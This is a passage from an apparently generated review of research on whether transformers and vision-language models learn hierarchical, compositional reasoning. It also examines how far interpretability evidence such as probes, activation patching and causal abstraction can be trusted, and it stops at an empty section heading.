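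Liu tested the models on training sequences, on new sequences of the same kind, on new combinations of known rules, and on sequences in which the common and rare rules were at different levels of the tree. The models did well on the first two tests. On the last two, they needed substantially more worked examples in the prompt, but they improved with more examples.

Liu also measured how much a layer's attention varied with the position of symbols in the tree, and called this specialisation. The average score went through three phases:

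| Training steps | Specialisation | What the models were learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5,000 | Rises from about 0.1 to 0.5–0.6 | To memorise training sequences |
| 5,000–15,000 | Stays at about the same level | To handle new sequences of the same kind |
| 15,000–35,000 | Falls slightly or stays level | To handle new combinations and shifted frequencies |

The score was low before training, so the structure did not come from the architecture alone. In models that predict the next symbol, the first layer's score was 0.24 on new combinations and 0.51 on the shifted frequencies. In models that fill in hidden symbols, the last layer was the most specialised, with scores of 0.52 and 0.51.

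Liu treats the matching values of 0.51 as a sign that both designs perform equally well, but these values measure attention, not accuracy. The timing is also weak evidence that specialisation produces generalisation, since specialisation rose most while the models were memorising and hardly changed when they began to generalise. Liu acknowledges that the link is a correlation and that only interventions could show a causal role. Unlike the bracket experiment, the tests did not include sequences on which a specific shortcut and the grammar lead to different answers. The study is therefore good evidence that training produces attention patterns related to the tree, but not that the models compute their answers by working through the tree.

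### Matching fragments of a multiplication

The best-known case against learned hierarchy is *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which represents multiplication, logic puzzles and a number-selection problem as graphs of small steps, much like the tree for the question about the red square. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right but only 4% of four-digit ones, according to Dziri's 2023 summary, also titled *Faith and fate*.

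The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed the written working. Continuing training for 420,000 steps didn't help.

Dziri and colleagues argue that such models match fragments of a problem to computations from training. The partial computations a problem needed had appeared in the training data much more often when the model's answer was right than when it was wrong. This suggests matching, but common fragments may also be easier for a model that follows a general procedure. The written working is stronger evidence. It contained at least one mistake in 82.3% of the correct answers to problems with a four-digit and a two-digit number, so the model can't have got those answers just by following its own steps.

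They also show that small errors add up in long problems. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it gets all 100 steps right only 37% of the time. As with the ten test grids in ConceptARC-100, occasional slips could therefore explain much of the decline, even in a model that has the right rule.

Later work showed that a very small transformer can learn four-digit multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a model with two layers and four heads per layer. After standard training on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right, and a 12-layer model did no better. The small model reached 100% when they included the intermediate steps at the start of training and then gradually removed them.

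The successful model's attention followed the structure of the problem. Number the digits of a and b from the right, starting at zero. The hundreds digit of the product then depends on

a₂b₀ + a₁b₁ + a₀b₂ + carry

Heads in the first layer attended to pairs of digits and stored information about each pair's product at earlier positions in the sequence. Heads in the second layer then retrieved the relevant information from those positions. The model that failed never learned the middle digits, which depend on the most products.

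Model size was therefore not the obstacle at this length. The researchers also got perfect accuracy without having the model write out its steps, by training it to predict the running sum internally. However, they trained and tested on four-digit numbers, so their result does not address the finding that GPT-3 failed on problems larger than those it was trained on.

### When two fragments are interchangeable

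"Pattern matching" is a vague charge until someone defines it. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, do so for tasks with two steps. Suppose a model's training data contain these facts:

- Ann's mother's birthplace is Rome.
- Bob's aunt's birthplace is Rome.
- Ann's mother's job is pilot.

A learner might infer that Bob's aunt is a pilot because "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" lead to the same answer, even if it has not read that both are the same woman, Carol.

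Formally, two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and the answers agree in all of them. Here k is 1, which is weak evidence, since two different women could both come from Rome. A dataset's coverage is everything reachable from the training examples by one or more swaps of equivalent fragments. By the coverage principle, if a learner generalises only through such swaps, the data do not determine its answers outside the coverage.

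The researchers tested this with random tables for both steps, so that no other regularity could help. Small transformers learned inputs with a higher k sooner, and their accuracy stayed at chance outside the coverage. No learner could have done better there, because the answers depended on random table entries that never appeared in the training data.

The more informative result is how much data the models needed inside the coverage. In a later version of the paper, *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, the researchers prove that with n possible symbols, a learner of this kind needs about

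N ≈ n^c training examples, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

so c is 2 when one shared context is enough and approaches 2.5 as the learner needs more. For two-step tasks they measured 2.26, which means that doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as much data. For three steps the exponent was 2.58. Increasing the model from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters did not lower the exponents.

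Training on written intermediate results helped because each step becomes a separate, easier prediction. It reduced the exponent for three steps from 2.58 to 1.76.

This behaviour is closer to composition than the term "pattern matching" suggests. In the models that succeeded, fragments with the same intermediate result had similar internal vectors, and Chang and colleagues confirmed by intervention that these vectors affected the answer. In the example, the model would have formed something like an internal representation of Carol, which a two-step computation needs.

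This did not hold when one symbol affected both steps. Suppose the word "mother" helps to identify Carol and also changes the answer to the question about her. "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" are then no longer interchangeable, even though both refer to Carol. After very long training on most of the possible combinations, a model reached 96% accuracy on such a task, but it represented the same intermediate result separately for different values of that symbol instead of using the shared intermediate step that the task's designers had in mind.

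### Skills learned in an unexpected order

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) followed small transformers as they learned arithmetic. People add from the right because each column may produce a carry for the next. Models that learned to add four numbers mastered the thousands digit first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer backwards, starting with the units.

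The researchers attribute this to correlations in the data. The hundreds digit of one input gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum, but a units digit alone gives none about the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers are random. Once a model has learned something about the carries, it can use weaker correlations in the lower digits. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random one, the models failed to learn most of the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

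This order of learning does not show that the final model uses a shortcut, since a model could learn the digits from left to right and still end up with a correct method. A sorting task provides better evidence. To put two four-digit numbers in order, one should compare the first digits that differ and ignore the rest:

| Numbers to compare | Hundreds digits | Units digits | Answers with mixed-up digits |
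|---|---|---|---|
| 6582 and 6689 | 5 < 6 | 2 < 9 | 3.61% |
| 6589 and 6682 | 5 < 6 | 9 > 2 | 6.63% |

In the mixed-up answers, the model swapped or repeated digits between the numbers. The units digits should not matter in either row, yet errors were almost twice as common when comparing those digits alone would give the opposite result. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to compare several digits in parallel but had not fully learned which comparison takes priority. The errors were rare, so the model followed the right order in most cases.

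Larger models, including a billion-parameter model pretrained on ordinary text, also learned addition from the left. Writing out the steps changed the order but did not produce the human one. The researchers also tested ten open language models on increasingly long arithmetic word problems, and accuracy fell as the number of terms grew. This is weaker evidence of the same problem, because models have more chances to make ordinary mistakes in longer sums.

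### A fact that training never used as the second step

A model may correctly name Carol as Ann's mother and Rome as Carol's birthplace, yet fail to give the birthplace of Ann's mother. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in eight-layer transformers trained on 40,000 invented facts. The models learned every fact on its own. They were also trained on two-step questions, but only ones built from 95% of the facts. The test questions used the remaining 5% as the first step, the second step, or both.

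The table shows results for a standard model and a "looped" one, whose top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| practised in two-step questions | practised | 100% | 100% |
| learned only on its own | practised | improves late in training | 97% |
| practised | learned only on its own | near chance | 97% |
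| learned only on its own | learned only on its own | near chance | 84% |

The standard model could use an unpractised fact as the first step but not as the second. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to which layers retrieve each fact. When the question is where Carol was born, the lower layers find "Rome" and the upper layers pass it on. When the question is where Ann's mother was born, the lower layers find Carol, so the upper layers have to look up her birthplace. They can do this only if they also learned that fact in training.

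Several experiments support the explanation. By the fifth layer, the model had an internal representation of the intermediate person, and replacing it with one from a different question about the same person did not change the answer. A linear function nearly reproduced what the upper layers did for single facts, but not for two-step questions. The most direct evidence is that training only the upper layers on the missing facts, without adding any two-step questions, raised accuracy substantially.

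The standard model therefore chains two real steps, even for combinations it wasn't trained on, so it does more than memorise. But its reasoning isn't fully general, because it can't apply the second step to everything it has learned.

### How data, depth and training change the result

Some of these studies seem to disagree because they tested different kinds of novelty:

| Study | What was new in the test | Result |
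|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Combinations of steps practised in the same roles | Success with enough data |
| Zhang and colleagues | A known fact in a new role | Failure when it was the second step |
| Dziri and colleagues | Larger problems than in training | Failure |
| Li and colleagues | Inputs on which two valid training rules disagree | Either rule, or neither |

Only the last of these tests directly pits a shortcut against a hierarchical rule. A model can also fail the others because it has learned the right steps but can't apply them in a new place or for long enough.

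Experiments that change one thing at a time are better evidence of what causes the differences. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, changed only the data, keeping a standard eight-layer transformer and a task like that of Zhang and colleagues. They added a second copy of each single fact, with a meaningless token in front that moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step. Accuracy on two-step questions with unpractised facts rose from near zero to perfect.

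Three variations suggest that the model had to learn the two-step rule from practised facts and also see both groups of facts in the same format. It still failed when only the unpractised facts appeared in the new format, and succeeded in part when only some of them did. When training included no two-step questions, it failed on all of them. Meeting both conditions worked completely on a small set of 200 entities, but may be harder in ordinary text, where nobody controls the position of each fact.

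Depth matters because a model needs layers to carry out the successive steps of a computation. No one-layer model learned to nest brackets. But more layers did not reliably lead to more hierarchy. Two-layer models nested more often than three-layer ones, and a 12-layer model still failed at multiplication. Looping helps because it lets the model use the same stored facts at both steps.

Looping has limits too. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) report that standard and looped transformers answered almost no two-step questions correctly when the intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-step training question. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, an intermediate entity like Carol would usually have appeared in other two-step questions, because only 5% of the facts were left out. This probably explains much of the difference in results.

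Zhang and Chen also show that the training objective matters. They built a looped model that passes the intermediate entity to its second pass as an ordinary input word. Two of its three versions answered the new questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answer. When the model was trained to predict every token, as language models normally are, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model still recalled both facts. Bai and colleagues likewise got a failing model to succeed by changing the training but not the architecture.

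Ordinary large-scale training has so far produced little of this ability. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of public text. The test gave them three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as one of them, then asked for a birth year they could only find by combining two of these facts. No model reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50% on the question alone, but lost most of that advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. The models had to answer immediately, so the result does not show how well they would reason in writing, where they could name the intermediate person first and treat the question as two single steps.

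## What must a finding about a model's internals show before it counts as evidence?

In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues could check what they saw in the attention heads against the models' answers on strings where the counting and nesting rules disagree. Nobody can check a large VLM as cleanly, because the shortcuts that fit its training data aren't all known. Researchers therefore look inside the model for the steps that lead from the red square to the colour of its neighbour. Most of their methods can give convincing evidence of such steps even when the model doesn't use them.

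### What each method supports

Two common methods are sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one concept. Causal abstraction compares a model with an explicit algorithm by changing corresponding steps in both.

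| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the red square's position | The activations contain the position | Whether the model computed it or uses it |
| A head attends to the red square | The head could take information from there | What it took, and whether that mattered |
| Ablating a component changes the answer | The answer depends on the component in some way | What the component computes |
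| Patching in activations from another image changes the answer | Those activations can cause the change | Whether the model normally works this way |
| A sparse feature responds to red squares, and strengthening it changes the answer | The feature can affect the answer | Whether the concept belongs to the model or to the dictionary |
| Swaps in the model match swaps in an algorithm | The algorithm predicts the effect of those swaps | Whether other algorithms predict it equally well |

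Attention maps are weak evidence because an attention weight does not show which information passes between two positions. In later layers, the vector at a patch may also contain information from elsewhere in the image, so a head that attends to the red square's patch may be collecting other information. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that single heads often respond to several unrelated things, so it is risky to assign a head one job based on a few examples.

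Sparse features have a different weakness, in that the list of concepts depends partly on the dictionary size researchers choose. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger dictionary were missing from a smaller one, and features in the larger one could be broken down into combinations of those in the smaller one.

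### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where the signal predicted the emotional situations. A scan measures many small volumes of tissue, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of them will find something unless researchers correct for the number of tests.

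*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI research has a similar problem, with deeper causes. It collects studies that obtained plausible explanations from networks with random weights, using methods that included probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery, causal abstraction and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. A random network has learned nothing, so any explanation of how it learned to do the task must be wrong.

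The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure its errors. They would report the uncertainty, and also run the same method on null models, which lack the mechanism in question. If they use B null models, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

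With 100 null models, none of which does as well, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper compares BERT, an early text transformer, with 100 copies of it that have random weights. Linear probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the random copies. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn from the labels that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. The probe's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that BERT's layers compute sentiment, though the result does not show that BERT ignores it. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies.

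A third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations for their names. Unlike the earlier controls, its null models kept the learned word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the final layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. The trained layers therefore add some spatial information, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest.

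Randomising all of a model's weights tests whether training mattered, while randomising all but the word vectors tests whether the later layers added anything. The distinction matters for VLMs too, because an image's pixels already contain its colours, so a probe may be able to detect "red" in a patch after very little processing by the model.

### Three circuits for one answer

A random control cannot show which explanation is correct when several fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. Ablation sets a component to 0.

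| Components left on | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly: A alone, B alone, and A and B together. Preferring the smallest does not settle which to choose, because A alone and B alone are equally small. A researcher who ablated only A might conclude that it does nothing, and would reach the same conclusion about B after ablating only B.

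Activation patching can distinguish between a circuit with only A, a circuit with only B, and a circuit with both. If we run the network with X = 0 but copy in the value A has when X = 1, the output changes to 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0. The reverse patch rules out the circuit with only A, so the correct description must include both components.

Large networks often have redundant routes, and when researchers remove one component, others may compensate. Nobody knows in advance which patches would distinguish between the possible explanations.

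### Swapping the carried one

Causal abstraction makes patching more demanding by requiring an algorithm that predicts the result of every patch. For 27 + 64, the usual addition algorithm adds 7 and 4 to get 11, writes 1 and carries 1, then adds 2, 6 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 91. If we replace that carry with the one from 18 + 11, where the carry is 0, the algorithm gives 81.

This is an interchange intervention. The sum 27 + 64 is the base input and 18 + 11 is the source. To do the same in a network, researchers take the part of its activations that they think stores the carry, copy it from the source run into the base run, and check whether the network now writes 81. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's so that corresponding interventions always have corresponding effects. Researchers usually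 report how close they came, as the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = swaps after which network and algorithm give the same answer / all swaps tested

A network rarely dedicates a few neurons to a variable such as the carry, so researchers use an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates, then translate the result back. In the standard method, distributed alignment search, they train the map so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The map can usually only rotate the axes, so the method assumes that the network stores the variable along straight directions.

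Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They proved that any algorithm for the task then fits any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible answer.
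- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to meet, at least approximately. For example, text and digital images are countable, and transformers with random weights have been shown to almost surely keep inputs distinct.

### Four inputs and eight labels

A toy network shows why so much flexibility is a problem. It receives one of four objects and should output "yes" for a red square or a blue circle, and "no" for a red circle or a blue square. It has memorised the numbers 1, 2, −1 and −2 for these objects, in that order. The next step outputs "yes" if the number is positive. The number's sign therefore already determines the answer in this layer, and no later step depends on the colour.

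Suppose someone claims that the layer stores the colour, and that a later step combines it with the shape. On this account a square must be red to get a "yes" and a circle must be blue. We need a map that splits the stored number into a colour and a remainder, and an unrestricted map can put the identity of the whole input into the remainder. Two colours and four remainders make eight labels:

| Colour | Remainder | Stored number | Network's answer | Where the label arises |
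|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | red square | 1 | yes | normal input |
| blue | blue circle | 2 | yes | normal input |
| red | red circle | −1 | no | normal input |
| blue | blue square | −2 | no | normal input |
| blue | red square | −3 | no | after a swap |
| red | blue circle | −4 | no | after a swap |
| blue | red circle | 3 | yes | after a swap |
| red | blue square | 4 | yes | after a swap |

The network determines only the first four rows. No input produces the other labels, so we can assign each of them any unused number, and we choose its sign to give the answer the algorithm requires. For example, a square whose colour is now blue should get a "no", so we pick −3. All 16 combinations of base and source then agree with the algorithm, so the IIA is 100%, even though the network's next step ignores colour.

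The algorithm could have given any answers for the last four labels, so there are 2⁴ = 16 algorithms with the same colour variable. All 16 are correct on the four normal inputs, and each can reach 100% with a suitable map.

Now suppose the map can only rescale the stored number. The number no longer has a separate remainder, so a swap replaces all of it and the network gives the source's answer. This agrees with the algorithm in eight of the 16 cases, which is no better than guessing. The perfect score came from the map, which had in effect stored the algorithm's answers.

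The general proof works similarly. Some coordinates keep a full record of the input, and the map translates each swapped state into one that leads to the desired answer. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training on a limited number of examples.

### High scores from random networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible maps to see how well they would do. In one task, a small network saw two pairs of items and had to decide whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results, so it is a small case of hierarchical reasoning. With the most flexible map, the best run on a network with random weights had an IIA of over 80%, compared with about 50% by chance, since the answers are yes or no.

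A second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the next word. Flexible maps reached almost 100% on language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models that were too small to learn the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

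Other results were less extreme. A third algorithm for the first task, which begins by copying one item, stayed near 50% even with the flexible map, and further experiments suggested that the map was too small for it. In the sentence task, the map failed on names that were not in its training data. It had apparently learned something specific to the training names, which a test with those same names could not reveal.

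When the map was restricted to a rotation, IIA in the sentence task rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do it. This makes the restricted map look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify preferring it. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A simple map may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way, but a powerful one may find variables that the network does not use.

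### False features with simple maps

Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a swap can join two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, g and n. No later layer uses g, which is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The network continues with "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. For both "the man next to the counter" and "the woman next to the counter", n is −0.5, so the network correctly continues with "is".

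Turn the axes by 45 degrees and swap only the coordinate along the diagonal, with the sentence about the woman as the source. The two states differ by (2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). The state for the man becomes

(−1, −0.5) + (1, 1) = (0, 0.5)

Now n is positive and the network outputs "are". In the network itself, g has no effect on anything, but the swap makes it look as though the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

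The researchers found such a feature in a real language model, Pythia-1B, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. That case is harmless because nobody would propose this rule for English. Their second case is more worrying because the rule is plausible. Llama 3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, and one hypothesis, from a benchmark for interpretability methods, was that it computes a carry. The researchers could not find a carry using rotations, but they did find one using the slightly more flexible map, and swaps made with that map changed the tens digit as predicted.

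But when the team removed the two dimensions that the map had used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. The small drop is strong evidence, though not proof, that the model hardly needs the supposed carry to add. The researchers acknowledge that a model may compensate for an ablation. The team could also use the same signal to change the sum by amounts other than 10, which no carry would do. A high IIA therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for this kind of claim, even with a simple map.

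### Assumptions that papers leave out

A patching result supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions. One is that the components the researchers found cover all the routes to the answer, which is false if they report only A in the network with two copies. Another is that patching does not open a route the model normally leaves unused, which is false for the parasite features. Lin and Liu (May 2026) argue that researchers should state such assumptions before claiming to have found a cause.

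They first examined ten prominent papers. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed some of them. None contained a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three had a partial check. Eight relied fully or partly on a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduced the model's behaviour, instead of arguing that the circuit caused that behaviour. The other two were about how such scores can fail.

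Two people then coded a larger sample of 30 papers. They again recorded no section on assumptions, and they judged that between 19 and 26 papers relied on a validation score, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements. These figures are limited evidence because the coders read only the abstracts and basic details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed about what counted as partial disclosure. The ten papers are better evidence, but Lin and Liu selected them by hand and only one person coded them, so they do not show how common the omission is.

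Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, explain what supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. This would take little work, but as they concede, authors could fill such a section with standard phrases. A stated assumption can also be false. Stating assumptions is useful mainly because other researchers then know what to test.

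### Restoring content, and the price

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply to the theorem. They are inclined to accept that, with unrestricted maps, almost every network implements almost every algorithm in a minimal sense. Philosophers have long made similar arguments about physical systems. In their view, such a claim can be true and still explain very little. A good explanation should also predict what the system will do in cases that were not used to find the explanation.

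Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child compares one pair, then the other, and then the two results, the same procedure should work when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails with arrows, the supposed internal variable for "same" was at best a variable for "same face". The toy map with eight labels would fail this test because it has no entry for a green triangle.

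Some evidence suggests that causal findings help with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a language model's internal features to predict whether its answers would be correct. The tasks included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On inputs unlike those used to find the features, features with a causal role in the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than features chosen without regard to cause. A feature merely fitted to the original examples should not have this advantage.

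The safeguard of restricting the map to straight directions may hide a variable that the network stores along a curve. Sutter and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. When researchers use a rotation and find no carry in Llama, the model may not compute one, or it may store it in a form that a rotation can't isolate.

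Random controls take fairly little compute. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, 20 null models are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, and many controls don't require retraining the model. But researchers have to repeat the whole analysis on each null model, which takes longer for a trained alignment map than for a simple probe. A random network is also a weak baseline. Beating it shows that training made a difference, but a model trained to use a shortcut would beat it too.

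Tests on new inputs require researchers to know which inputs are new. They can withhold combinations from a probe or a map, but usually not from the training data of a large VLM. Tests that predict a model's errors need enough errors, and a model that is right 99% of the time makes only about ten per 1,000 questions. All these tests can check only explanations that someone has already thought of. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. It used Fourier transforms, a method that researchers understood only after reverse-engineering the network.

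### Four checks for evidence about VLMs

Suppose researchers claim that a VLM answers the question about the red square by storing the square's location and then looking to its left. Four checks would make it much harder for such a claim to pass by accident if it were false, and they work best together. Prediction needs to be paired with an intervention, because the attention heads that predicted nesting did not cause it. A successful intervention also needs other support, as the false carry in Llama shows.

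1. The finding beats a random or shuffled control. The same method should do clearly worse at finding the location in a VLM with random weights, or when the researchers shuffle the locations among the images.
2. A targeted intervention changes the answer as predicted and little else. If the researchers replace the stored location with that of a green square, the model should name the colour to the left of the green square. Its answer to "how many objects are there?" should stay the same.
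3. The finding holds for new combinations. A probe or map that the researchers fitted without any blue squares should also find the location of a blue square, and the intervention should still work.
4. The finding predicts the model's errors. When the stored location is wrong, the model should tend to name the colour to the left of that wrong location, and not just any wrong colour.

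## Do features that grow more abstract with depth show hierarchical reasoning?

Researchers who examine VLMs layer by layer usually find local visual detail such as edges, colours and textures in the early layers, and whole objects and their meanings in the later layers. A network that recognises cows by the grass around them could show the same order, so the order alone doesn't establish that a model reasons in steps, even though it looks a lot like such reasoning.

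The same is true of the picture with a blue circle to the left of a red square. Here are two invented models that both answer "blue" when asked for the colour of the square's neighbour:

| Layers | Model that finds the neighbour | Model that names the other colour |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Colours and edges in each patch | Colours and edges in each patch |
| Middle | A blue circle and a red square | A blue circle and a red square |
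| Late | Selects the object to the left of the red square | Selects the colour that the question does not mention |
| Last | The word "blue" | The word "blue" |

Probes for colours, objects and words could give the same results for both models at every depth.

Some of the order is also inevitable, because a VLM starts with small patches and has to finish with a word, so its layers must turn one into the other whatever rule the model follows. A model could also chain steps without its features becoming more abstract, for instance by going from one object to its neighbour and then to the neighbour's neighbour.

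### Does the image turn into language?

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, tried to measure how much a model's image and question positions reveal about the answer at each layer. Let V be the average vector over the image positions, L the average over the question positions, and Y the answer. The information that V and L together give about Y splits into four parts:

I(V, L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

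R is redundant information, which either vector supplies alone. U_V is information available only from the image positions, and U_L is information available only from the question positions. S is synergy, which requires both. For example, if the answer is "yes" whenever an object has the colour named in the question, neither the object's colour nor the question may reveal anything about the answer alone, but together they determine it.

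These quantities can't be computed directly from vectors with thousands of dimensions, so Wu and colleagues compressed the vectors, transformed them to follow a roughly Gaussian distribution, and used a formula for Gaussian variables. They applied this method to the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B on six types of question. The part unique to the image positions was highest in the first layers and then declined. The part unique to the question positions rose steeply from around layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total in the last layer. LLaVA-1.6-7B showed nearly the same pattern, with 81%. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models translate visual evidence into language instead of fusing the two.

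"Language-unique" refers to where the information is, not where it came from, and attention can copy information from the image to the question positions. The 82% is therefore not the share of answers the model could give without the image.

The estimated amounts of information are also doubtful. The final-layer totals range from 14 to 32 bits, but the information about an answer cannot exceed the uncertainty about that answer, and even 14 bits would require about 16,000 equally likely answers. The researchers call their estimates a proxy, so the trend across layers is probably more useful than the amounts. They also report that synergy is under 2% of the total in the last layer, but their own figures for LLaVA-1.5 average about 6% and exceed 2% for every task. Averaging over all image positions may also erase information about which colour belongs to which shape, so low synergy is weak evidence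 that the model does not combine colour and shape.

To test their account, Wu and colleagues blocked the question positions from attending to the image in every layer of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that image-unique information, synergy and total information would all rise. All three rose in only two of the six tasks, one on relations and one on logic. In an attribute-query task, the information unique to the question positions rose by 9.5%, which they interpret as compensation. But if that information had come from the image by the blocked route, it should have fallen. The experiment therefore gives little support, at least for that task, to the idea that late "language" information is translated vision.

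### Words shown as pictures

Image encoders show the order of abstraction more clearly. *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) rendered words as images in many fonts and sizes, so that an encoder could process both a photograph of a horse and the written word "horse". The study compared a CLIP model with two encoders trained without captions, DINO and MAE, all with about a billion parameters. At each layer, it trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on written words, and vice versa.

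In CLIP, recognition of photographs improved steeply from about 40% of the way through the network, and of written words from about 60%. Transfer, where a classifier trained on one also works on the other, began to rise noticeably only after 90%. Other probes detected letters and word length in early layers, parts of speech at intermediate depth, and categories of meaning such as "animal" or "tool" only near the end. DINO and MAE learned to recognise both photographs and words, but with hardly any transfer between them. A larger DINO, with 7 billion parameters and four times as many training images, developed some transfer without being trained on captions.

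The study has good controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near chance. Because longer words make wider pictures, the researchers subtracted a probe's score on blank rectangles of the same width. They also found that a photograph of a horse matched "horse" better than "house" in CLIP's deepest layers.

Yet CLIP's reading ability suggests that a progression from letters to meaning can still come from a shortcut. Karki and colleagues cite *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2024), which found that about half of CLIP's training images contain text and that most of the captions for those images repeat it. A model can match many such images to their captions by linking letter shapes to words, without recognising anything else in the picture. The version of CLIP that Karki and colleagues studied had different training data, so this explanation may not fully apply to it.

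When Karki and colleagues matched pictures of fruit to written descriptions, CLIP did best on number, then on size. It was much worse on direction, such as "apple right of banana", which was its weakest relation and the one that matters most for the red square. These results come from probes and similarity scores on encoders alone, and the researchers acknowledge that the results do not show what a full VLM does with the information.

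### Following a count through the layers

*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how little a probe can establish. It reports that a linear probe can read the number of objects in simple synthetic pictures with over 99% accuracy before the language model has processed the image. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself was correct only 76% of the time when counting up to ten black dots.

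They therefore used activation patching on 100 pairs of pictures with the same layout but different numbers of dots, such as three and five, and checked whether the model then gave the other picture's number. Copying activations at the image positions changed the answer up to about layer 15. After that, the effect shifted to the last position of the prompt, where it peaked at layer 23. The correct number also began to appear among the model's ten most likely next words between layers 19 and 26.

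This is much stronger evidence than a probe gives that the model moves a number from the image to the place where it writes its answer, but it does not show how the model obtained the number. A model that estimated the count from the amount of black could show the same transfer, because two extra dots also add black to the picture. Qwen must also use another method, because it was right 73% of the time on realistic generated pictures of objects, but that method need not be counting the objects one by one.

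The team also trained the model further on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons, using extra training signals and settings aimed at the attention heads that seemed to matter for counting. Accuracy rose from 73% to 85% on the realistic pictures and from 59% to 64% on a separate counting benchmark, so the improvement extended beyond dots and polygons. But ordinary training on the same pictures accounted for more than half of each gain, so only part of the improvement supports the proposed circuit.

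### How circuit tracing works

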